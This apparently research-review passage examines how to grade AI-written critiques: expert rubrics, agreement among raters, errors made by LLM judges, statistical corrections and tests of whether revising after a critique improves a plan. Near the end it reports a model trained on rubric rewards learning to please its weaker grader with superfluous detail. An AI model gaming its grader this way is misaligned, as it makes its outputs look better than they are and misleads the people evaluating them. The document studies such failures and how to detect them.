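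| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Compared with Cooper, Finnveden thought the objection was less central but more successful, and they gave the same overall score. All four considered it a good objection to one of several advantages.

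The rubric also handles false claims differently than MetaCritique and ReviewScore do. A wrong claim lowers the correctness score but usually leaves the product of centrality and strength unchanged. Even if 90% of a critique is bad arguments, it should get the same product as its one good argument would alone. Critic B's false claims about the city's legal powers and the drivers' union would lower B's correctness score, but the objection about full buses would still give B a much higher product than Critic A.

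### Comparing a grader with the experts

Cooper and colleagues use the human ratings to test how well AI models grade critiques. Their main measure in 2025, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares how the model and the expert rank two critiques of the same position. The loss is 0 if the rankings match, the difference between the expert's two overall scores if they are reversed, and half that difference if the model rates the critiques equally.

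If an expert rates two critiques 0.8 and 0.3 and the grader reverses them, the loss is 0.5. If the expert's scores were 0.45 and 0.43, the loss would be only 0.02, which makes sense because another expert might easily have reversed them too. The loss for a position is the average over all its pairs. If the expert in the first example rates a third critique 0.1 and the grader correctly puts it last, the loss for the position is (0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.17. The overall loss is the average over all positions.

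This measure ignores how high the scores are. A grader that gives 0.95 and 0.9 to the critiques the expert rated 0.8 and 0.3 has no loss, even though it scored a weak critique as excellent. The measure is therefore enough for a council that only wants to know which of two critiques to read first, but not for one that wants to know whether either is worth reading.

A second measure compares the scores themselves. If the expert found the critique reasonably clear, the loss is the sum of

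- 0.5 × the difference in overall score,
- 0.2 × the difference in centrality times strength,
- 0.1 × the difference in clarity,
- 0.1 × the difference in correctness,
- 0.05 × the difference in dead weight, and
- 0.05 × the difference in single issue.

If the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, each weighted 0.5, because the other scores mean little when the critique is too unclear to understand.

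Suppose a grader overrates the critique about Alice by 0.4, both overall and on centrality times strength, and agrees with the expert on everything else. The loss is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28. For comparison, the loss between Cooper's first ratings and those of three other human raters averaged 0.14 to 0.16. The best AI model at the time, GPT-5, had a loss of about 0.21.

Cooper and colleagues avoided squared error, a common alternative, because it rewards graders for giving scores near the middle. If every true score were 0 or 1, a grader who was right 80% of the time would do better by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark now uses the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. This measure doesn't penalize a grader for consistently scoring too high either.

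### Where six raters still disagreed

To test their claim that people can agree about arguments, Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques from a set of 52, spread over 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's, then discussed them for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only in response to a reason, never just because others disagreed.

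On the second measure above, each rater's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. Almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right agreed closely on how strong the critique was. This is the most direct evidence for the idea behind the dataset, but it is a single case.

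Most of the large initial differences came from reading the position or the critique differently, or from expecting different amounts of detail in a refutation. Some were simple mistakes, such as misjudging how much of a critique was true. Three large disagreements survived the discussion:

- In one, the raters understood a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
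- Another concerned a claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critic compared a person born without legs with one whose government removed them at birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing the raters found the comparison.
- The last concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. The ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken this into account.

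The housing proposal is the closest of the three to a real plan, and the same dispute could easily arise over free buses. "The city will lose its fare income" is true and important, but every councillor who supports the pilot knows it. Whether it counts as a criticism depends on whether the plan has dealt with it, which a short summary may not show.

The final agreement probably overstates how well a new group would agree. The average included each rater's own scores, which pulled it towards them. The raters were also colleagues who had worked on or discussed the same dataset. In the recreated NIH panels, discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. The instruction to change ratings only for a reason should have reduced this effect, but nobody repeated the discussion with a second group.

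Much of the improvement may not have required a meeting. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, and their average distance from the group's eventual verdict fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see ratings from AI models while rechecking, but felt they helped much less than the second look did. An organiser who cannot spare eight hours of six people's time could at least ask each expert to grade the critiques twice.

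### One person's standard

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques herself. Having one main rater keeps the standard consistent, but it also means that an AI model scores well largely by agreeing with her. In the example about freedom, she gave the critique 0.35 and the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, so a model that agreed with the majority would have lost marks if hers were the only rating.

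Cooper and colleagues estimate from disagreements between raters that even an ideal grader would score only about 85 out of 100. The estimate accounts for random differences between people like the current raters, but it can't show how a group with different training or values would rate the same critiques. Few outsiders can test this, because the dataset is available only on request.

For philosophy, a small group with similar training may be a reasonable choice to score critiques, but a public plan affects people who would not accept that group's standard so readily. A careful outsider can often judge a critique's strength, since it depends mostly on reasoning and evidence. Centrality depends on what the plan is for, which passengers and traffic analysts may see differently. A council could therefore keep one set of strength scores and collect separate centrality scores from each group.

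### From philosophical positions to plans

Several of the rubric's rules would, with little change, work well for plans. A critic who says only that a policy "could have other downsides" should get a strength of 0, because everyone knows that, while one who names a specific downside can score well. The remark that a plan "does not justify its claims" should also get 0 unless the critic says which claims and why they are doubtful. A critic does not lose marks because a flaw in a proposed method would be easy to fix. Hiring ten more drivers may solve the free-bus pilot's main problem, but the pilot would have failed if the critic had not pointed that problem out.

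Two other rules would cause trouble for critiques of plans. Raters have to read a text fairly literally and give a centrality of 0 to an attack on a claim that is not in the text. If the free-bus plan's only stated aim is to cut car trips, the objection that it does nothing for poorer residents would score 0, even though some councillors might consider that the best reason to spend the money elsewhere. Raters also interpret an ambiguous position mainly in the way that is hardest on the critic. This is fair in a debate, but in a plan the ambiguity can be the weakness. If nobody can tell whether the budget pays for ten drivers or thirty, a critic who points this out should not lose marks because one reading is harmless.

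The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. In philosophy, knowing that most experts reject a view is a poor substitute for knowing their reasons. But if five transport planners who have run free-bus schemes all expect the buses to fill up, their opinion is evidence about what will happen, and a grader of plans should give it some weight.

The biggest difference is that objections to plans are often about facts. Under the rubric, raters should check logical claims as far as is practical, but empirical claims only where this is easy. Otherwise, they can use their own uninformed estimate of whether the claim is true. If an objection depends on the buses being full, a rater who has never seen the passenger counts might think this 50% likely. The rater would then give the objection about half the strength it deserves if the buses are full, and far too much if they are empty, regardless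 of how well the critic argued.

Liu, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only claims that someone could settle from the paper or its supplementary material. The same filter would remove many of the most useful objections to a plan. For example, a reader can't tell from the free-bus plan alone whether the drivers' union will cooperate or how many commuters can work from home.

A grader also has to keep the size of a danger separate from its probability. Suppose a critic explains in convincing detail how a drivers' strike would stop every bus. The explanation shows that the pilot depends on the drivers, so the claim that they will keep working has a centrality near 1. But if the chance of a strike is only 5%, the argument should reduce confidence in the pilot by only about 5%. A grader impressed by the detail may give the critique a high strength as well. Whether or not the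 strike happens, the outcome alone would not show that the warning was badly argued or that 5% was too low.

A council could deal with both problems by combining premise checking with the LMCA scores. The grader would first list the critique's premises, as in the table about full buses, and mark each as a fact, a forecast or a value judgement. The bus company could supply the passenger counts, and forecasters could estimate how many drivers would switch. The grader would then use their answers to score centrality and strength. This would take longer than rating the critique from its text alone, so it makes sense to start with the critiques that would most weaken the case for the plan if they were true.

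## How reliable are models as graders of critiques?

Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique by hand, even for short texts. A council that asks several AI models to criticise every plan could collect hundreds of criticisms a week. A judge model could grade them overnight. Whether the council should rely on the model's grades depends on how closely they match experts' grades and on which criticisms the model gets wrong.

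### Grading philosophical arguments

On LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical and political arguments, Epoch AI reports a judge's score as its correlation with the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain noise, even an ideal judge would score about 85 and account for about 72% of the variation in them (0.85² = 0.72).

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is broader than LMCA, which makes up 60% of it. Another 20% tests whether a model's probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and the last 20% is a multiple-choice test of decision theory. Neither of these involves grading a critique. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

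The other two tests can add at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling, and they loosely expect models to start reaching it around mid-2027.

A judge's mistakes can be hard to notice. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave 0.9 out of 1 to the critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument that blamed the wrong premise. Human raters had scored it at or near zero. Opus 4's explanation worked through all seven dimensions of the rubric in order and praised the critique for its precision, so someone who read only the explanation would have had little reason to doubt the score.

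Showing the judge rated examples first made it reason more carefully and prevented some of these mistakes. Cooper and colleagues now grade new critiques this way. They give the judge the rubric and three expert-rated critiques of a text before it rates a fourth, and they describe its ratings as fairly accurate. A council could do the same by having an expert rate three critiques of each plan.

A judge could also score well on LMCA by recognising writing style instead of assessing the critiques' quality. In the 2025 version of the dataset, critiques written by AI were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge could match many of the experts' ratings from style alone. That skill would not help a council whose critiques all came from AI models.

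### Grading criticisms of scientific papers

Kim and colleagues tested three judge models on the 908 criticisms of *Nature*-family papers that two scientists had graded. The judges could open each paper's files and search the web, but could not visit the publishers' websites. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the first scientist.

| Grader | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
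|---|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

The models seem almost interchangeable with a second scientist, but the correctness figures can mislead because the scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct. A judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with them more often than any grader in the table, even though it would have caught no errors.

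The criticisms on which both scientists agreed are more informative. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 that both rejected, and rejected 41 of the 743 that both accepted, or about 6%. A council that used this judge to filter out false objections would lose few good ones but would still be left with about a third of the bad ones.

Kim and colleagues read through GPT-5.4's errors. When it wrongly rejected a criticism, it had typically found something in the paper that answered part of the criticism and treated all of it as answered. For example, one reviewer asked for sample sizes to be reported in a consistent place, and GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually reported them somewhere. It might similarly dismiss the criticism that the free-bus plan has too few drivers on the grounds that the plan hires ten.

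The criticisms the judge wrongly accepted tended to use precise technical language. For example, an AI critic called one paper's method mathematically impossible because of a known problem with data that record only proportions. The judge accepted this criticism, but both scientists rejected it because the method dealt with that problem.

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 is lenient towards AI critics and strict towards human ones, since 10 of the 13 criticisms it wrongly accepted came from AI and 29 of the 41 it wrongly rejected came from humans. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the published agreement rates imply that AI wrote about 25 of the 36 false criticisms (those that both scientists rejected). GPT-5.4 therefore accepted about 40% of the false AI criticisms and 27% of the false human ones. It rejected about 4% of the valid AI criticisms and 6% of the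 valid human ones. With so few errors, both differences could be due to chance.

Some mistakes also spread from one grade to the next, because GPT-5.4 graded all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation. One set of human reviews contained comments that seemed to be about a different paper. After GPT-5.4 identified these, it also dismissed comments from the same reviewer that were about the right paper. Grading each criticism in a new conversation would prevent this, but GPT-5.4 would have to reread the paper each time.

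The three model judges agreed with one another much more than with the scientists. Any two judges gave the same significance grade 85–89% of the time, while a judge and a scientist did so only 54–65% of the time. The models seem to share a standard of importance that differs from the scientists'. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody knows which standard is closer to the truth.

Most of the judges were also poor at predicting which grades the scientists would disagree on. Kim and colleagues sorted the criticisms into ten classes by how the two scientists graded them and where they disagreed, then asked the judges to predict the class. Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. Always naming the most common class would have been right 32.8% of the time. A council therefore can't rely on a judge to pick out the criticisms that need a human opinion.

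When grading critiques of plans, a model judge is likely to be least reliable at rating how important each problem is. GPT-5.4 tended to rate importance by whether fixing a problem would change a paper's main result, so it gave too little weight to concerns about rigour, scope and practical relevance. A plan has no result yet, so the judge would need a different test, such as whether the free-bus pilot could still cut car trips if nobody fixed the problem.

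### What an F1 score of 50% means

Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to build PeerReview Bench, which scores critics on 78 papers without new grading by experts. It uses two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the critic's criticisms that the judge considers correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.
- *Recall* is the share of the human reviewers' criticisms that the critic also raised, counting only those that had passed the same three tests when scientists graded them.

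As in MetaCritique, F1 combines precision (the share of a model's criticisms that the judge passed) and recall (the share of the human criticisms that the model raised), so a low value on either pulls it down. Ten of the 12 models scored between 41% and 51%, and the other two scored lower. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 50.9%. The judge passed 93.8% of GPT-5.4's criticisms, but the model raised only 26.6% of the human ones, so its F1 was 41.4%.

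An F1 of 41% partly reflects how many criticisms the critic was allowed to make, and doesn't mean that 59% of a critique is wrong. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, its recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6%. An F1 of 100% is not a realistic target, since one human reviewer typically raises only about a quarter of another's criticisms.

Scientists had already graded reviews by three of these critics, so their grades can be used to check the judge. The last column shows F1 recalculated using the share of criticisms that the scientists judged to pass all three tests.

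| Critic | Precision, AI judge | Precision, scientists | Recall | Published F1 | F1 with scientists' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 53.1% | 38.4% | 50.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 60.0% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 50.2% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 43.0% |

The judge gave two of the three critics much higher precision than the scientists did. For GPT-5.2 the gap was 29 percentage points, which small differences in the papers and reviews cannot easily explain. If the scientists' precision is used instead of the judge's, GPT-5.2 drops from second place to third and the three models are almost level. The benchmark can show that a critic misses most of what human reviewers found, but a lead of a few points may come from the judge's bias.

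### Training a judge on expert ratings

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether expert ratings could correct a judge's mistakes. The researchers used LMCA ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The model rates a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. The researchers average the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so the same critique always gets the same rating. Because experts' ratings are uncertain too, the training penalised small errors much less than large ones.

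Training improved the judge's rankings in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower. The table shows the results for one test set.

| Who wrote the weak critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
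|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model overrated bad critiques from both sources, but it was about three times as likely to give one a near-perfect rating if an AI had written it. The researchers suggest that the model may have treated features of AI writing, such as fluency and confidence, as signs of quality, or that the gap may come from how Cooper and colleagues built the dataset. They used judge models to select AI-written critiques, including some that the judges had rated highly by mistake, so the bad ones in the dataset were more likely than usual to fool a judge. The researchers consider this selection effect fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool this particular model.

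The researchers tested the model on rewritten versions of the critiques to find out whether it had merely learned to recognise certain wording, and the improvement remained. The results for Mandarin translations were less clear. In two of the five splits, the trained model did worse than the original model. Longer training helped in the one split where they tried it, cutting the ranking error on translations from 0.084 to 0.055.

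The rewriting test rules out memorised wording, but the model might still be responding to superficial cues that can survive rewriting, such as a confident tone or a tidy order of points. Even before training, the model gave nearly the same rating to a critique and its rewritten version, so exact wording probably had not misled it.

The drop to 0% is based on only 100 critiques, so the trained judge could still badly overrate as many as 3% of weak ones. Emery Cooper also rated nearly all of the critiques, so a judge trained on the ratings largely learns her standard. A council would need to have critiques of real plans rated by people whose priorities it wants the judge to follow.

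### Correcting for a judge's known errors

Researchers can correct a judge's totals if they know how often it errs. Kim and colleagues did this for a simpler task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two criticisms made the same point. They first labelled 164 pairs by hand. GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the true matches (its *sensitivity*) and 96.8% of the non-matches (its *specificity*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction. Let θ be the true share of matches, p the share the judge reports, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge reports a match either because it recognised a real one or because it mistook a non-match for one:

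p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 article on screening tests in medicine:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

With GPT-5.4's error rates, the effect depends on how common matches are:

| Judge reports | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ 0.839 | about 2% |
| 20% | (0.20 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ 0.839 | about 20% |

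At a reported rate of 5%, the judge flags 50 of every 1,000 pairs, but only about 19 are real matches. The other 31 are false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many of them when nearly all pairs are non-matches. At a reported rate of 20%, there are about 26 false alarms and 26 missed matches per 1,000 pairs, so the errors cancel out in the total. The correction fixes only the total and does not identify which 31 of the 50 flagged pairs are wrong.

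*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's sensitivity and specificity aren't known in advance, so people have to estimate them by grading a sample by hand. A small sample can make the correction very uncertain. Kim and colleagues' percentages imply that GPT-5.4 made three mistakes on 94 non-matches. With two mistakes, a reported match rate of 5% would be corrected to 3.4%, and with four, to 0.9%. The same uncertainty affects their published estimate that 5.1% of pairs of one human and one AI criticism match, which has a plausible range of 0.3% to 9.0%.

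The correction can also give impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

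The results of a judge that misses most problems are even harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in AI agents' conversations with customers. With a sensitivity that low, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true rate from that. Before trusting a judge's report that a critique contains no false claims, the council should check whether that judge ever reports any.

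The hand-graded sample also has to resemble the criticisms that the judge will grade. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 hand-graded answers for each of the two conditions it compared, too few to show which had the higher rate. A larger sample would have reduced the uncertainty, but the researchers would still have had to assume that the judge made errors at the same rate on other answers.

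That assumption can fail when the same correction is used for several critics. Suppose an AI and a human each write 100 critiques, 50 of them good in each case. The judge accepts 80% of the good critiques from each, but it also accepts 29% of the AI's weak critiques and 10% of the human's, as the untrained Qwen model did. It therefore rates 54.5% of the AI's critiques and 45% of the human's as good. If the council corrects both figures with the average false-acceptance rate of 19.5%, they become 58% and 42%, which widens the gap even though the two critics are equally good.

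The remedy is to have experts grade a sample of each critic's criticisms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a second method, PPI++, which requires such a sample. In its simplest form, PPI++ starts with the experts' pass rate on the sample and adds the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the criticisms and its pass rate on the sample. If experts pass 60% of the sample, and the judge passes 75% of the sample and 80% of all the criticisms, the estimate is 60 + (80 − 75) = 65%.

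### Who grades the grader?

The corrections assume the hand grades are correct, but the scientists who graded the *Nature*-family reviews disagreed about significance two times in five. If an expert has to check the judge, someone may also have to check the expert, and so on. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* answers a similar objection by arguing that its judge is anchored to human labels rather than replacing them, and that the study reports the judge's remaining errors. The chain of checks then ends with people, who can still be wrong but whose reasons others can inspect.

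Spot checks work best if experts grade a random sample of criticisms, including ones the judge rejected, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the recommendation study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the sample was too small to tell whether this had influenced the labels. Finding rare errors also requires a large sample. If the judge makes a certain mistake on 5% of criticisms, a random sample of 20 will contain no examples of it 36% of the time. Experts also need to read some of the plans themselves, because checking criticisms won't reveal a problem that every critic missed, such as rush-hour buses being full.

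Using judges from different developers protects against a model favouring criticisms written by related models, although the evidence of such favouritism is mixed. When GPT-5.4 graded criticisms written by GPT-5.2, its grades matched the scientists' more often on correctness than they did for AI criticisms in general (90.0% against 85.3%), but less often on significance (52.5% against 59.4%). Judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same criticism only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed so closely about significance that a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it would be from three independent judges.

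A council could also let the critic respond to challenges. Kim and colleagues have built a reviewing service in which an author can challenge a criticism and the AI then defends or withdraws it. A similar exchange in front of a judge could correct the mistake of treating a partial answer as a full one. If the judge dismisses the objection about staffing because the plan hires ten drivers, the critic can reply that the timetable needs thirty. But the judge may also accept a confident reply that contains no new evidence, and the exchange won't reveal a weakness that both the critic and the judge have overlooked.

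*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more adversarial design, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. AI models set one another mathematics questions, and an answer counts as correct unless another model can prove that it contains an error. The critic has to give specific evidence that can be checked on its own, such as a counterexample or the location of a faulty step. A critic can also object that an answer leaves out too much to be verified, or that the question makes no sense.

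A panel of judge models then votes on the objection, leaving out the models involved in the dispute. Unanimous verdicts stand. If the panel is split, people examine the disputed point rather than the whole solution, and if they can't settle it, the result is dropped. Marro and colleagues tested this with eight models. The rankings were stable, correlated well with conventional benchmarks, and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people. A judge may therefore not need to be as capable as the critic if the disputed claim is narrow enough.

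Part of this design would suit plans. A critic who says that the budget pays for ten drivers but the timetable needs thirty can point to two pages, and a clerk can compare them. But no page proves that commuters will go back to their cars, or that the money should go to poorer passengers instead. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best where most errors can be proved from a short excerpt, and that this isn't the case for subjective questions. They also define correctness relative to the critics, the judges and the effort available, so a plan that survives has only withstood the objections that these particular models thought of.

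A blind spot shared by all the judges is especially hard to catch with this design, because people review a case only when the judges disagree. If every judge considers the number of drivers a minor detail, the vote is unanimous and no human checks it. Having people review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would help. A council could also test its judges on critiques whose correct grades are clear, such as a plainly written one that points out the missing drivers and a polished one that complains about the dates on the posters. If all the judges prefer the polished one, they share a blind spot.

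## Does acting on a critique make the plan better?

Planners usually ask for a critique to improve their plans, so a researcher can test a critique by having a planner revise her plan with it. Judges then compare the two versions without knowing which is which. Nobody has to list the plan's weaknesses first or grade each criticism. If similar planners work without the critique for comparison, a warning that prevents the failure it predicts counts in the critic's favour, which it wouldn't in an outcome check.

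### What to compare the revised plan with

Most plans improve when their authors look at them again, with or without a critique. Suppose 120 transport teams each draft a free-bus plan, and a researcher assigns them at random to four groups of 30. Judges score every plan out of 100 before and after revision:

| What the team receives | First draft | Final plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no time to revise | 50 | 50 | 0 |
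| Two hours to revise | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Two hours and a general checklist | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Two hours and an AI critique | 50 | 61 | 11 |

In a study with only the top and bottom groups, the critique would appear to add 11 points. Six of those come from the extra time and two from having any document to work through. The critique adds three points over the checklist, which serves as a placebo.

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams on language processing and machine learning. Some teams worked with AI and others without it, and every team submitted a revised version after a week. Human reviewers scored the revised proposals higher than the first drafts in both conditions, and their scores showed no significant advantage for the teams with AI. The comparison between the two kinds of team is rough, because they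 worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

The choice of judge also affected the result. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores than the others, but the human reviewers saw essentially no difference. A researcher who used only GPT-4.1 as the judge would have concluded that AI help made the proposals better.

### When the right answer is known

Improvement is easier to measure in mathematics, where a revised answer is either right or wrong. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 2,093 solutions to mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, about half of them correct. Each model had to criticise each solution step by step and then correct it if necessary. It scored a point for each final answer that was right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

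OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 65.6% and GPT-4o 55.1%. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but any critic could turn right answers into wrong ones, which the averages don't show. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o did this far more often than it fixed wrong answers, and only 30.5% of the answers were right after its corrections. When the six models in the study criticised their own solutions, five ended up with fewer right answers than they started with.

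Tang and colleagues adopted this test because a critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. They had graduate students check critiques that an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, would have graded by verdict alone. About a third of the critiques with a correct verdict were low quality. Some correctly called a solution wrong but blamed the wrong step.

In RealCritic, however, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so it may get the right answer by solving the problem again without using its critique. Tang and colleagues checked 100 cases and found that 98 followed the required order of critique first and correction second, but this doesn't show that the critique led to the correction. A stricter test would give the critique to a different model and compare that model's corrections with those it makes on a second attempt without a critique.

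### A rubric from a finished study

No answer key can show whether a revised free-bus plan is right. One substitute is a rubric drawn from a similar, completed project. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract from each of a set of published papers a research goal and ten features that a good plan for that goal should have. An AI grader then checked new plans for those features, counting a feature only if that part of the plan also met seven general standards, such as being specific, justified and worth its cost.

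Goel and colleagues used the rubrics to train a model to write plans, but the same rubrics could be used to test a critique by scoring a plan before and after revision. They also checked unusually thoroughly whether the scores are meaningful. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours on 100 research goals, with three experts comparing two plans for each goal. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan.

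Each pair contained one plan from the trained model and one from the same model before training. The table shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan, where 50% would mean no difference.

| Question | Trained model's plan favoured |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
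| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training on rubrics made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out. Revising a plan in response to a critique could easily have the same effect, because the simplest reply to most criticisms is to add something. A free-bus plan that gains a passenger survey, a refund scheme and leaflets in six languages would satisfy more of a rubric, but it would be harder for the transport department's six people to carry out.

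The experts' belief that the trained model's plans would lead to better results is also only a forecast, since nobody carried out the plans. Such forecasts were a poor guide to actual results in Si and colleagues' study.

Goel and colleagues also found that a model can learn to write plans that suit its grader. Late in training, scores from the AI grader used for training kept rising, but scores from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped improving on some of the standards. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Longer plans also tend to satisfy more rubric items, so the researchers capped them at 750 words. Anyone who scores revised plans with a rubric needs a similar limit and should keep the rubric hidden from both the critic and the planner.

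A project can score poorly even on the rubric derived from it. In Claude Sonnet 4's grading, AI-written summaries of the original studies' approaches satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items on average, largely because the summaries were vague. A low score may therefore mean that a plan is badly written up rather than bad. Scores for single plans are also noisy. The majority verdict of three AI judges agreed with the experts' verdict only modestly beyond chance (kappa of 0.30).

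### Do people act on AI feedback?

A critique can improve a plan only if someone acts on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers act on AI critiques, using 31,020 papers posted online in early 2024. For about half of the papers, the researchers received an email with a link to an AI critique. Over the next month, those papers averaged 0.005 more revised versions than the rest.

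That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only one additional revision for every 200 papers. The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the critique was probably larger. But the comparison group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues decided against a placebo email because authors might have dismissed an empty message as spam. When they examined the changes, they found slightly more revisions of substance, which suggests that some authors used the critique, but they did not measure whether the papers got better.

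People respond more often when the feedback arrives while they are still working. At the ICLR conference in 2025, an AI system read about half of the reviews human reviewers submitted and suggested improvements. It pointed out vague complaints, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that 26.6% of the reviewers who received suggestions then edited their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The true effect is a little smaller, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. Including them lowers the figure to about 22%.

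Reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions overall, with little difference between types. Thakkar and colleagues then picked 100 cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions. Two researchers compared the original and edited reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the edited one in 89 cases. This shows that reviews tended to improve when reviewers took most of the advice, but not how much the average review gained from being offered it. The best measure of that is the random comparison, in which reviews selected for feedback grew by 14 words more than the others.

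The feedback had little visible effect later in the review process. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected to receive feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance is a poor measure of whether the feedback worked anyway, since a clearer review of a weak paper should help the conference reject it.

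### Advice to 640 entrepreneurs

The strongest field test, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), involved 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafés. Of these, 322 received a business adviser built on GPT-4, which answered their questions on WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received business training guides, which served as a placebo because earlier research had found that such guides almost never affect performance. The owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months.

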